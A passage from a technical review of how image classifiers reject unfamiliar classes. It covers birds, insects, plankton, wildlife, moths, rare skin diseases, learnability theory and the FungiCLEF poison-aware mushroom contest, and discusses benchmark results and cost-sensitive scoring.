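These bird networks may have been poor at rejecting relatives because they were weak classifiers, naming only 67.4% of listed birds correctly. The insect network was 82.9% accurate and also better at rejecting relatives. Vaze and colleagues' bird classifier was more accurate than either and had a higher AUROC, even on its hard unlisted species. These three results are consistent with accuracy helping, but the species and the difficulty of the unknowns differ between them. Better evidence comes from networks that Lang and colleagues trained on the same birds with coarser labels. A network trained to name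 genera had an AUROC of 76.0% on birds from unlisted genera, and a network trained to name species did better on the same birds.

### Training against family resemblance

If shared features cause the familiarity trap, a network might escape it by relying on features that only one species has. Lang and colleagues tried to bring this about with a hierarchy-adversarial loss:

loss = L_species − λ × (L_genus + L_family + …).

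Each L is the cross-entropy loss for naming the bird at that level, and λ sets the weight of the coarser levels. Extra output layers learn to predict the genus and family from the network's features, while the rest of the network learns to make those predictions fail. That part must also identify the species, so in theory it keeps the features peculiar to each species and drops those that relatives share.

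They also tried the opposite, rewarding the network for getting the genus and family right. The table gives results for unlisted species one step away.

| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: AUROC | Insects: accuracy | Insects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Genus and family rewarded | 66.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% |
| Genus and family penalized | 67.6% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 76.6% |

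The penalty helped a little, and the reward helped almost as much. Lang and colleagues found that the penalty moves unlisted birds away from their listed relatives in the feature space and the reward pulls them closer, so greater distance from relatives can't explain both gains. Averaging five ordinary networks raised the AUROC for birds to 70.1%, slightly more than the penalty achieved in a single network. The penalty also made the networks worse at rejecting more distant species.

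One result does count against relying on accuracy. As Lang and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty, the classifier rejected close relatives better but became less accurate on listed birds. At very large weights, both got worse. Up to a point, then, a developer can trade one for the other.

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) object that the penalty needs a family tree, which many subjects lack. Their method gathers each known class into a compact cluster, well separated from the others, to leave room for unknowns in between. It uses label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident. With three species and smoothing of 10%, the target for a photograph of species A is 93.3% for A and 3.3% for each of the others. SmoothOperator smooths more when a photograph is already clearly separated from other classes. It smooths less when the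 photograph lies near a competing class, and this lighter smoothing pulls the photograph toward the center of its own cluster.

On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, this generally improved on four existing training methods, by up to 4.7%. But the competing classes are all listed ones. A photograph of species A gets a stronger pull if it lies near species B, but not if it lies near where death caps would fall, because training includes no death caps.

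### Stronger encoders and confident mistakes

Developers can also start from a better encoder, the part of a network that turns a photograph into features. DINOv2 is a large encoder trained on an internet-scale set of unlabeled images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that such encoders detect unknown classes far better than encoders trained on ImageNet, and that DINOv2 does especially well when the differences between classes are subtle. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, the more accurate of the two models also rejected unknown animals better, with an AUROC of 99.6% against 99.2%.

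Chen and colleagues warn that a stronger encoder can make confident mistakes more common. They compared DINOv2 with ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, on 50 listed and 50 unlisted aircraft models. The last column covers only the unlisted aircraft that the classifier classified with at least 90% confidence.

| Encoder | Score | Listed aircraft accepted and correctly named | High-confidence unlisted aircraft accepted |
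|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 10.1% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2 | Softmax confidence | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 20.4% | 92.8% |
| DINOv2 | Energy | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The rise from 48.4% to 86.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. With ResNet-50 and softmax confidence, the system rejected or misnamed nine in ten listed aircraft, and a system that rejects nearly everything will also reject many unlisted aircraft. The two encoders also give high confidence to different sets of unlisted aircraft. If one encoder gave high confidence to 100 of them and accepted 48, while the other gave high confidence to 50 and accepted 43, the second would have the higher rate but make fewer mistakes. The table does show that a system with much better features can still accept most of the unlisted aircraft to which it gives high confidence.

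This classifier also had not learned aircraft particularly well. Chen and colleagues left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it, and softmax confidence then had an AUROC of 64.8%. The network of Vaze and colleagues, which had learned its features from aircraft, reached at least 82.3% on unlisted aircraft from the same collection. A general encoder does not replace training on the target classes, and people who trust good classifiers could fairly cite this result in their favor.

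### Demanding evidence from the predicted class

Chen and colleagues propose a method called EGUR-A, which takes the class that the classifier prefers and checks whether the photograph has enough in common with that class. It uses four conditions:

- Support requires the photograph's features to lie close to those of training photographs of the predicted class. Each class has its own distance limit, since some classes vary more than others.
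- Uniqueness requires the photograph to be clearly closer to the predicted class than to any other listed class.
- Local consistency requires enough of the nearest training photographs to show the predicted class.
- Prototype advantage requires the photograph to be closer to the average of the predicted class than to that of its nearest competitor.

Each condition gets a strength from 0 to 1. The local risk is 1 minus the lowest strength, so that a good result on one condition can't make up for a bad one on another. EGUR-A then combines the local risk with a risk based on the residual:

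risk = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk.

Suppose a death cap that the app labels species A has a strength of 0.2 for support and 0.9 for everything else, with a residual risk of 0.3. Its local risk is 0.8. The total risk is 0.70 if α is 0.8 and 0.40 if α is 0.2, so α can determine whether the app accepts the mushroom. EGUR-A sets α using only known images, based on how stable the two risks are and how many known images the system would still name correctly.

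Three of the four conditions compare A with other listed species. A death cap that resembles A and no other edible mushroom would pass all three, so it could be rejected only on support or the residual. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate unknowns from a known class when their features fully overlap.

To compare the methods fairly, every threshold was set to reject the same share of listed images. The table shows how many high-confidence unlisted images each method still accepted. ViM is an earlier method that combines the residual with the logits. The third column uses 500 ImageNet classes with similar unlisted ones.

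| Method | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| Residual alone | 33.8% | 7.0% | 32.3% |
| Four conditions alone | 19.6% | 22.8% | 51.0% |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |
| Listed images rejected | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |

(The four conditions alone rejected slightly more listed aircraft and ImageNet photographs than the last row shows.)

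EGUR-A beat ViM on all three collections, but on aircraft it did no better than the residual alone. In each column, one of its two components did at least as well without the other. Combining them means a developer doesn't have to know in advance which will work. This advantage depends partly on a correction to α that Chen and colleagues introduced because their initial rule put too much weight on the four conditions. Without the correction, EGUR-A would have accepted 11.0% of the high-confidence unlisted aircraft. They then tested the corrected rule on a collection of cars they had not used to design it, and it picked the best of the five values they tried.

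EGUR-A also rejects many images of listed classes. Of every 100 photographs of listed aircraft, it rejected 70, named 27 correctly and misnamed 3. For birds, it rejected 41 and named 58 correctly. Much of its improvement over the original softmax threshold comes from rejecting more images. On birds, that threshold rejected 24% of listed images and accepted 44% of high-confidence unlisted ones. Making the threshold as strict as EGUR-A lowered the 44% to 26%, about three quarters of the way to EGUR-A's 20%.

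### Plankton and wildlife

The aircraft classifier's mediocre accuracy can't explain the results on plankton. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a smaller version of DINOv2, with a trained final layer, to three plankton collections, two from the Baltic Sea and one from a Swiss lake. The unknowns included organisms outside the target classes and things like bubbles and fibers.

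| Collection | Accuracy on known classes | Unknown images with at least 90% confidence | AUROC | Known images lost when rejecting 95% of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic zooplankton | 96.6% | 28.0% | 91.6% | 31% |
| Baltic phytoplankton | 96.4% | 50.4% | 88.3% | 36% |
| Lake plankton | 97.6% | 38.5% | 89.3% | 38% |

The classifiers identified known classes correctly almost every time, but they also gave high confidence to between a quarter and a half of the items outside those classes. Close resemblance was not always the cause. In the Baltic zooplankton data, bubbles and fibers received at least 90% confidence 57% of the time, compared with 24% for unlisted organisms.

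The classifier mostly assigned each unknown category to one or a few known ones. It usually labeled bivalves as gastropods, for example, so a sea full of young clams would appear to be full of snails. A mushroom app that made the same kind of mistake would identify nearly all specimens of a poisonous species as one edible species, and an average over many unknown species would hide this.

The last column allows a rough comparison with the foraging app in the earlier example, which should stop answering "edible" when the chance of poison exceeds 0.3%. If 5% of finds were deadly lookalikes, and the app had the zooplankton classifier's error rates, it would accept 5% of the lookalikes and 69% of the edible mushrooms. About 0.4% of the mushrooms it approved would then be deadly, just above the limit, and it would reject almost a third of the edible ones. Achieving these rates would also require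 the right threshold, which may be hard to find. The plankton researchers had to choose theirs using other unknown categories. On the zooplankton, their threshold for rejecting 95% of unknowns removed so many known organisms that the estimated makeup of the samples was off by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Results for larger animals look better. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, trained one classifier on African animals and one on animals relevant to Sweden. Their score compares the softmax probabilities with a second set based on the photograph's distance from each class's average, and treats disagreement or doubt as a sign of an unknown animal. The score reached an AUROC of 93.4% for the African classifier and 95.4% for the Swedish one.

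The unknown animals included giraffes, zebras and ostriches, although Huo and colleagues describe them as visually similar to the known ones. Hartebeest, which do resemble the listed wildebeest, made up less than 2% of the unknown images. The encoder, BioCLIP-2, may have been trained on some of these species, because the researchers took part of their data from TreeOfLife, a collection associated with the BioCLIP encoders. Here too, rejection lowered accuracy, from 86% to 78% on buffalo and from 89% to 78% on rhinos.

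The best score depended on the classifier. PostMax, which adjusts the logits for the overall size of the features, was best for the African classifier at 94.2% but fell to 80.6% for the Swedish one. NNGuide, which uses the nearest training images, was best for the Swedish classifier at 97.8% but did worse than plain softmax confidence for the African one. A developer who can test only on known species cannot tell which of these scores to use.

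### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived because neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether an image comes from an unknown class. A distance score measures how unusual the image's features are, and a confidence score measures how uncertain the model is about which known class to pick. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several listed classes, so a model should be uncertain about which one to pick. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to tell these photographs from unknown ones, the AUROC was only about 60%.

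Their strongest argument is that more data on the target classes makes some methods worse at detecting unknowns. These methods estimate how uncertain a model is about its own parameters and reject images when that uncertainty affects the classification. With unlimited photographs of edible mushrooms, this uncertainty would shrink to nothing, leaving no basis for rejecting a death cap. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, the method did get worse at detecting unknowns as the known data grew.

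The argument is less decisive against larger encoders. Li and colleagues also trained their simple classifier on these encoders' features for both known and unknown images. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, its AUROC on a difficult collection was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but they measured it with a linear classifier on fixed features, and a more flexible classifier or further training might reduce it. An AUROC near 95% also means that the features contain most of the information needed to recognize these unknowns. The scores that use only known images did consistently worse than this classifier, so part of the remaining problem is finding the relevant features without examples of unknowns.

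Li and colleagues also don't think that adding examples of unknowns is an easy fix. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training with such examples, called outlier exposure, also lowered a network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of classes it knew. An app trained this way might reject edible mushrooms more often in poor light.

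### Adding related moths

In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Central American moths. They trained a network on listed species alone, then added auxiliary species, unlisted relatives used only as examples of what to reject. They tested it on other unlisted species, some from the same region as the listed ones.

CUBE finds the listed species that each auxiliary moth most resembles and trains a separate rejection output for each of those listed species. It therefore learns a boundary for each one rather than a single category for everything unknown. It also stores the average features of each auxiliary species. If a new photograph is closer to one of these averages than to the predicted species' average, that counts toward rejecting it.

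| Training | Accuracy on listed species | AUROC, local unlisted moths | AUROC, other unlisted moths | AUROC, insects other than moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed species only | 93.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Auxiliary species, simplest version | 93.5% | 94.9% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Full CUBE | 94.9% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.2% |

The classifier trained only on listed species did well at rejecting even local relatives, and most of this ability came from learning the target classes. But the simplest use of auxiliary species improved rejection even though accuracy on listed species fell slightly, so the network learned something about relatives that accuracy does not measure. For local moths, the unlisted moth outscored the listed one in 7.1% of pairs, and the full method reduced this to 4.2%, a drop of about 40%.

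Better classifiers therefore reject unknowns better on average, with some exceptions, but the improvement is not enough for safety. It comes closest to being enough for cattle muzzles. The plankton classifiers were nearly as accurate, but their developers would still have had to discard about a third of the known organisms to keep out 95% of the unknown ones.

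## Does training on some rare diseases help a model notice others?

In the moth experiment, training a network on some unlisted species helped it reject others that were not in its training data. Medicine is a harder test because hundreds of rare diseases can turn up in a clinic, and developers may have only one or two cases of each for training.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a contest on this problem in 2019, which 64 teams entered. They received 25,331 images covering eight diagnoses, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The images came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that cuts the glare from the skin. Some of the 8,238 test images showed conditions outside the eight, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category.

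In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) compared the algorithms with 18 dermatologists. On conditions the algorithms had not been trained on, the algorithms were right 6% of the time and the dermatologists 26%. The three best algorithms overall were right only 1% of the time on these conditions, although they beat the dermatologists on basal cell carcinoma (91% to 70%) and moles (76% to 56%). Their skill at distinguishing the known diagnoses did not extend to noticing other ones.

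The dermatologists had an advantage because they already knew conditions such as scars and eczema. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that anyone can recognize an unfamiliar disease as unfamiliar. It fits at least as well with the view that one has to know the lookalikes to spot them.

### What the contest rewarded

The scoring rules that ISIC (2019) published used the average

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₉) / 9,

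where R is the share of a category's images that the algorithm labeled correctly. The winning algorithm scored 63.6% and labeled 1.6% of the untrained images correctly. Perfect performance on those images would have added about 11 points. But an algorithm that uses the ninth label more freely also applies it to some images of the eight known diagnoses, and a loss of one point on each of the eight cancels a gain of eight points on the ninth. A rule that caught 40% of the untrained conditions would have lowered the score if it cost the known diagnoses more than 5 points each on average.

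Teams therefore had some reason to use the ninth label sparingly. The top 25 algorithms averaged an 11% success rate on untrained conditions, the same as picking one of nine labels at random. The scoring can't fully explain this, though, because the dermatologists also had a higher AUROC, which does not depend on how readily someone uses a label.

The top 25 algorithms called 47.1% of the images from classes they weren't trained on malignant: 32.4% basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. Most of these images showed harmless inflammation or scars, which tend to be pink, as basal cell carcinomas are. So the typical error was a false alarm, which would frighten a patient and lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A mushroom app that calls a death cap edible makes the opposite, more dangerous error. The contest provides little evidence on how often an algorithm would call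 a cancer it wasn't trained on harmless, and its score penalized calling a scar a mole as much as calling it a melanoma.

The winning team had tried to prepare for the ninth category by also training on images it collected itself, of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. The result counts against the view that developers should train on lookalikes. It may have happened because the extra images came from a different source than the contest's. If the network learned to tell the two sets apart by image quality, it may have treated a wart photographed at one of the contest's clinics as familiar.

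### Sixty-eight rare diseases in training, 65 others in the test

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, drew the common and rare diseases from the same clinics, so an image's source was a much weaker clue to whether the disease was rare. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the known classes, and the other 199 were rare. They trained on 68 of the rare conditions, which had 1,111 cases in total, used another 66 to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 65.

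Their method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives every rare training disease its own label. The network has 94 outputs, 26 for common diseases and 68 for rare ones, and its loss is

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ × [−log p(group of y | x)].

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct disease y. The second uses only the probability of the correct group, common or rare, which is the sum of the probabilities of the diseases in it. Suppose a training photograph shows a rare disease, and the network gives that disease 20%, the other rare diseases 40% in total and the common diseases 40%. The first term is 1.61 and the second 0.51, so with λ at 0.1 the loss is 1.66. Moving probability from the common diseases to any rare disease, even the wrong one, lowers the second term.

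In use, the system adds up the probabilities it assigns to all 68 rare diseases and declines to answer if the total is too high. This means it can decline on a new disease that doesn't match any of them well. For example, if it assigns 5% to each of 12 rare diseases, the total is 60%.

The table compares this loss with other methods on the same network, pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The AUROC is for the 65 diseases the network never trained on.

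| Training | Accuracy on common diseases | AUROC, unseen rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases only, softmax confidence | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Common diseases only, Mahalanobis distance | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| Single reject class | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Separate rare labels, no group term (λ = 0) | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 50.5% | 71.3% |

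Training on some rare diseases did help the network notice others. With the hierarchical loss, the network rated a rare case as more familiar than a common one in 20.6% of pairs, about a quarter fewer mistakes than the 27.9% for softmax confidence without rare diseases in training. Most of the improvement over a single reject class came from the separate labels, although none of them was correct for any rare disease in the test. Guha Roy and colleagues' explanation is that a single reject class lumps unlike things together, which was also Dhamija and colleagues' objection to it. If λ is too large, the network mainly learns to sort common from rare, and both results get worse.

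Training on rare diseases also made this network more accurate on common ones, but results from three other networks, pretrained on different data, are evidence against better knowledge of the target classes as the explanation for the gain. When Guha Roy and colleagues replaced the reject class with the hierarchical loss in these networks, accuracy on common diseases fell by 2.3 to 5.3 points, while AUROC rose by 2.0 to 2.3 points. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the researchers stopping each network's training at the point where it best rejected the 66 rare diseases set aside for choosing settings.

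#### How many rare diseases it takes

Guha Roy and colleagues then varied the number of rare diseases in training.

| Rare diseases in training | Cases | AUROC, unseen rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.1% |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1% |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4% |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7% |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4% |

The paper reports no sign that the improvement levels off, but the evidence is thin because the last 17 diseases added only 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. The number of diseases and the number of cases also rose together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more diseases from the effect of more cases. Seventeen rare diseases raised AUROC by only one point, which adds to the doubts about relying on a short list of poisonous species.

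Averaging several networks improved detection further. Five networks with the hierarchical loss reached an AUROC of 81.6%, while five with a reject class reached 77.8%, less than a single hierarchical network. Guha Roy and colleagues also built a more varied group from a pool of 40 networks by repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the results on the 66 diseases set aside. This procedure picked three networks first trained on everyday photographs and two first trained on unlabeled skin images, all five using the hierarchical loss. Together they reached an AUROC of 83.0%, with 76.3% accuracy on common diseases. The unlabeled images came mainly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand and may have included some of the test diseases, so part of that last gain could come from prior exposure.

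This group did best on high-risk conditions, with an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 81.4% on medium-risk ones and 83.3% on low-risk ones. The high-risk figure is based on only 64 cases. Dermatologists rated each condition by its worst outcome without treatment, so the high-risk category includes hives, which are rarely fatal and may not resemble any harmless condition on the list.

### A cost matrix for the skin clinic

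Guha Roy and colleagues also compared systems by cost, using figures that a dermatologist had checked.

| Truth | System names a common disease | System declines |
|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare disease | 1 | 0 |

The varied group of networks had a lower cost than a simpler group of five reject-class networks, whatever share of rare cases the systems had to decline. Its cost was lowest when it declined 92% of the rare cases. If the scores for common and rare cases follow bell curves of equal width, a system with an AUROC of 83% would have to decline about half of the common cases to decline 92% of the rare ones.

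That balance also depends on how often rare diseases appear. They made up 44% of the test cases, but only about 20% of cases in the remote dermatology service that supplied the data. With fewer rare cases, the threshold that best strikes that balance would be more lenient, and the system would catch fewer of them.

The figures also give too little weight to dangerous errors. Suppose a patient has a rare disease with probability q, and the system is sure which common disease the patient has otherwise. Naming the common disease has an expected penalty of q, and declining has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (1 − q), so declining has the lower penalty only when q is above one third. Guha Roy and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 to represent lost trust in the system, so confusing two rashes is penalized as heavily as mistaking a rare cancer for a rash. If the penalty for missing a dangerous disease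 were 100, the system should decline once its chance exceeded about 0.5%. An AUROC of 89% doesn't establish that a system can estimate chances that small.

### New diseases and new cameras

More recent tests on skin, eyes and colon tissue suggest that the kind of outside example matters a great deal. Anudeep and Sundaresan trained their system to reject everyday photographs from ImageNet, then tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROC for each.

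| Known images | Withheld classes from the same collection | Related images from another source | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 54.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Retinas | 59.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colorectal tissue | 69.2% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

For skin, the images from another source were smartphone photographs, many showing the same cancers as the known images. The system detected the change of camera almost every time but performed close to chance when the disease changed. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 95% of the withheld skin lesions, 91% of the withheld retinal conditions and 84% of the withheld tissue classes. Its AUROCs were still the best of the six methods compared. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 44.8% on the withheld skin lesions, which is worse than chance.

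The skin result may be too pessimistic, because the paper lists melanoma among both the known and the withheld diseases. If this isn't a misprint, the system had to reject a disease it had learned to accept. The retinal and tissue collections don't have this problem, but the retinal classifier learned 16 conditions from 846 images and named only 66% of known cases correctly.

Guha Roy and colleagues reached 79% with a single network trained on rare skin diseases, while Anudeep and Sundaresan reached 54% using everyday photographs instead. The two studies used different diseases, cameras and networks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the outside examples. Anudeep and Sundaresan did not include hierarchical outlier detection in their comparison because they considered newer methods more representative, so they did not test whether real diseases would have worked better than everyday photographs.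 But their results show how easily a network learns to recognize an image's source instead of the disease, which may have happened to the winner of the 2019 contest.

#### Distance scores on skin images

A developer without rare cases to train on could instead measure an image's distance from the known diseases, but the results on skin are discouraging. In Guha Roy and colleagues' first comparison, Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence. They point out that it requires estimating a 512 × 512 table of how the features vary together, and that some diseases had too few cases for this. In Anudeep and Sundaresan's system, two distance scores had AUROCs of 68% and 70%, averaged over every kind of unfamiliar skin image, compared with 85% for a score based on the network's probabilities.

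Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, found that some distance scores did worse than guessing. The networks had learned to ignore whether an image came from a dermatoscope or a smartphone, which developers might want in a system that has to work with both. Tran then tried to detect the smartphone images with eight scores. The five based on distance had average AUROCs between 39% and 45%, because the smartphone images looked more typical of the known diseases than new dermatoscope images did. In one set of networks, the smartphone images' median squared distance from the nearest class average was 8.6, compared with 13.5 for the dermatoscope images.

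Simple classifiers trained on the same features, with labeled examples from both sources, reached 72% to 81%, so the features contained information about the source that the eight scores did not capture. The test was severe, since the training was meant to hide this difference, and distance scores averaged 83% on one conventional network. The outside images also differed in source, and the audit did not test new diseases. But it does show that an unfamiliar skin image can lie closer to the known classes than their own members do.

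### When more examples of known diseases cannot help

A theoretical result explains why a model may be unable to learn to detect some unknown diseases, however many known cases its developer collects. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a system trained only on known classes can learn to reject unknown ones.

Suppose a common rash and an unlisted disease sometimes look identical. This overlap includes 30% of photographs of the rash and 40% of photographs of the unlisted disease. The system makes no mistakes on photographs outside the overlap, but for those inside it, the system must either name the rash every time or decline every time. The table gives the share of all patients for whom each policy is wrong, in two clinics that differ only in how common the unlisted disease is.

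| Patients with the unlisted disease | Errors if the system names the rash | Errors if the system declines | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | Name the rash |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | Decline |

A system trained only on photographs of the rash gets the same training data in both clinics, so it will follow the same policy in both, and any policy will be wrong in one of them. More photographs of the rash would not change this.

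In Fang and colleagues' terms, let α be the share of inputs from unknown classes, R_in the error rate on known inputs and R_out the error rate on unknown ones. The overall error is

(1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

They call detection learnable if some training method gets as close as one likes to the lowest overall error its models can achieve, given enough known examples, for every situation under consideration. They proved that this requires

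lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

for every α. This means that a single model must be able to come as close as one likes to the best result on known and unknown inputs at once. In the example, a model that always names the rash has an R_in of zero, and one that always declines has an R_out of zero, so the right side is zero. But the lowest overall error is 8% in one clinic and 12% in the other, so the condition fails.

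Detection of unknown classes can be unlearnable even when they never overlap with the known ones. If the unknown classes can lie anywhere outside the known ones, a finite set of training photographs leaves gaps in which an unlisted disease could fall. Fang and colleagues proved that many ordinary kinds of model therefore cannot learn detection, including standard neural networks when the number of possible inputs is infinite. But if every unknown input lies at least some fixed distance from every known one, the nearest-neighbor score works under a few further conditions, given enough data. They consider it an open question under what conditions detection is feasible for unknown classes close to the known ones.

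*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) qualifies some of these results by also considering a weaker standard of learnability, under which the amount of data needed can depend on the situation. Some problems are learnable only in this weaker sense, and the paper gives training methods for every case it finds learnable. Error-free detection remains impossible in general when known and unknown classes overlap.

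Useful systems are still possible under these theorems. Detection is unlearnable when no method is guaranteed to approach the best possible result in every situation, but a method without that guarantee can still have an AUROC of 80% on the diseases that turn up in a clinic. The theorems also assume that the developer has no examples of unknown classes. Photographs of the unlisted disease would reveal the shared range of appearances, and patient records could show how common the disease is, so the system could choose the right policy for each clinic. Guha Roy and colleagues' 68 rare diseases help in this way with another disease only to the extent that it resembles them.

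Even then, the system in the first clinic would be wrong for 8% of patients. Avoiding those mistakes takes more evidence, and sometimes a better image is enough. Combalia and colleagues cite studies in which experts' accuracy on melanoma was about 71% with the naked eye and 90% with a dermatoscope. If two diseases still look the same, a doctor can take a biopsy.

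## What happens when benchmarks charge more for poisonous and venomous mistakes?

The score in the skin contest counted every wrong diagnosis equally, however dangerous. In 2023 and 2024, FungiCLEF, an annual mushroom-identification contest, instead set a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous. Many species in its tests were also missing from the training data. Its results can therefore show whether penalizing dangerous errors more heavily makes a system safer, and whether this also works for species the system was not trained on.

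Most of the photographs come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where members of the public submit finds and experts confirm the species. In both years, teams received 295,938 training photographs of 1,604 species. The 2024 test covered 1,398 species, of which 649 did not appear in training (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*). The correct answer for those 649 species was "unknown". Systems could also use the date, place, habitat and substrate (what the mushroom was growing on).

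### Three scores and three winners

The 2024 contest had three scores, called tracks. In its task description, ImageCLEF defines the loss as an average over observations, where an observation is one mushroom with one or more photographs.

- Track 1 charges 1 for every wrong answer, including a wrong or missing "unknown".
- Track 2 charges 100 for a poisonous mushroom called edible and 1 for an edible mushroom called poisonous. It charges nothing for confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones.
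- Track 3 is the sum of the other two, and it decided the ranking.

A different team won each track. The system Etheredge (2024) describes in *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification* had the lowest naming loss, 0.240. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) had the lowest poison loss, 0.072, with the system in *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi*. Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024) won overall with a combined loss of 0.362, using the system in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*. Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024) report in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* that a team whose official entry had finished last submitted a new system after the deadline, with a lower combined loss than any of the winners.

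The table gives losses on the private part of the test, which teams could not use to tune their systems.

| System | Naming loss | Poison loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etheredge | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| Chiu and colleagues (after the deadline) | 0.216 | 0.129 | 0.345 |

The winners' combined loss here is 0.401. The official figure is 0.362, which Chiu and colleagues list as a score on the public part. On the private part, the winners led Etheredge by only 0.006.

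### What a poison loss of 0.072 means

The poison loss combines two kinds of error:

loss = 100 × (share of observations that are poisonous and called edible) + (share that are edible and called poisonous).

The best system's loss of 0.072 means that it called a poisonous mushroom edible at most about 7 times per 10,000 observations. The maximum, 7.2, assumes that every error was of this kind. The same loss could also come from 720 false alarms and no dangerous errors, and the true mix lies somewhere between.

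Most of those 10,000 mushrooms are harmless, so a forager would also want to know what share of the poisonous ones the system missed. The 2023 results allow an estimate. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, report that the winning system called 5.31% of poisonous mushrooms edible and 2.05% of edible ones poisonous, with a poison loss of 0.153. These figures fit together if 2.5% of observations were poisonous:

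100 × 0.025 × 0.0531 + 0.975 × 0.0205 ≈ 0.153.

The other three teams' figures also imply that 2.5% of the test mushrooms were poisonous, so the 2023 winner missed about one poisonous mushroom in 19. If the 2024 test had the same share, the best system missed at most one in 35.

For species on the list, that would meet the foraging app's limit in the earlier example, where the chance of poison had to be below 0.3% for the app to answer "edible". Even if only half of the answers named an edible species, 7 dangerous errors among those 5,000 answers would be a rate of 0.14%. But this is an average, and some species could be much riskier.

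The ranking also depends on very few errors. Picek and colleagues describe the private portion as a fifth of the 22,412 test observations. In a set of that size, a loss of 0.072 means at most three dangerous errors. One more would add 0.022, which is more than the gap between the two best poison losses in the table and several times the winners' overall lead.

### How teams lowered the poison loss

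Better evidence on whether pricing works comes from experiments in which a team changed one part of its system and tested it on the same mushrooms. Wolf and colleagues started with a network that gives each of the 1,604 species a probability. Their poisonous re-ranking then works as follows:

1. Find the most probable species.
2. If it is edible, find the most probable poisonous species.
3. Divide the top probability by a factor α.
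4. If the poisonous species' probability is higher than the result, name the poisonous species instead.

The final system used an α of 13. If it gives an edible species a probability of 60% and the most probable poisonous species 5%, it names the poisonous species, because 5% is above the threshold of 60% / 13 = 4.6%. On the validation data, with an α of 10, re-ranking cut the poison loss from 0.181 to 0.076 and raised the naming loss only from 0.410 to 0.416.

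If calling a poisonous mushroom edible counts 100 times as much as the reverse mistake, Elkan's rule would call a mushroom poisonous once the chance of poison exceeded about 1%, which suggests a much larger α. But raising α from 10 to 20 made the poison loss slightly worse. One likely reason is that Wolf and colleagues trained with heavy label smoothing, which gives every species some probability whether or not the photograph supports it, so a small probability for a poisonous species is little evidence that the mushroom is poisonous.

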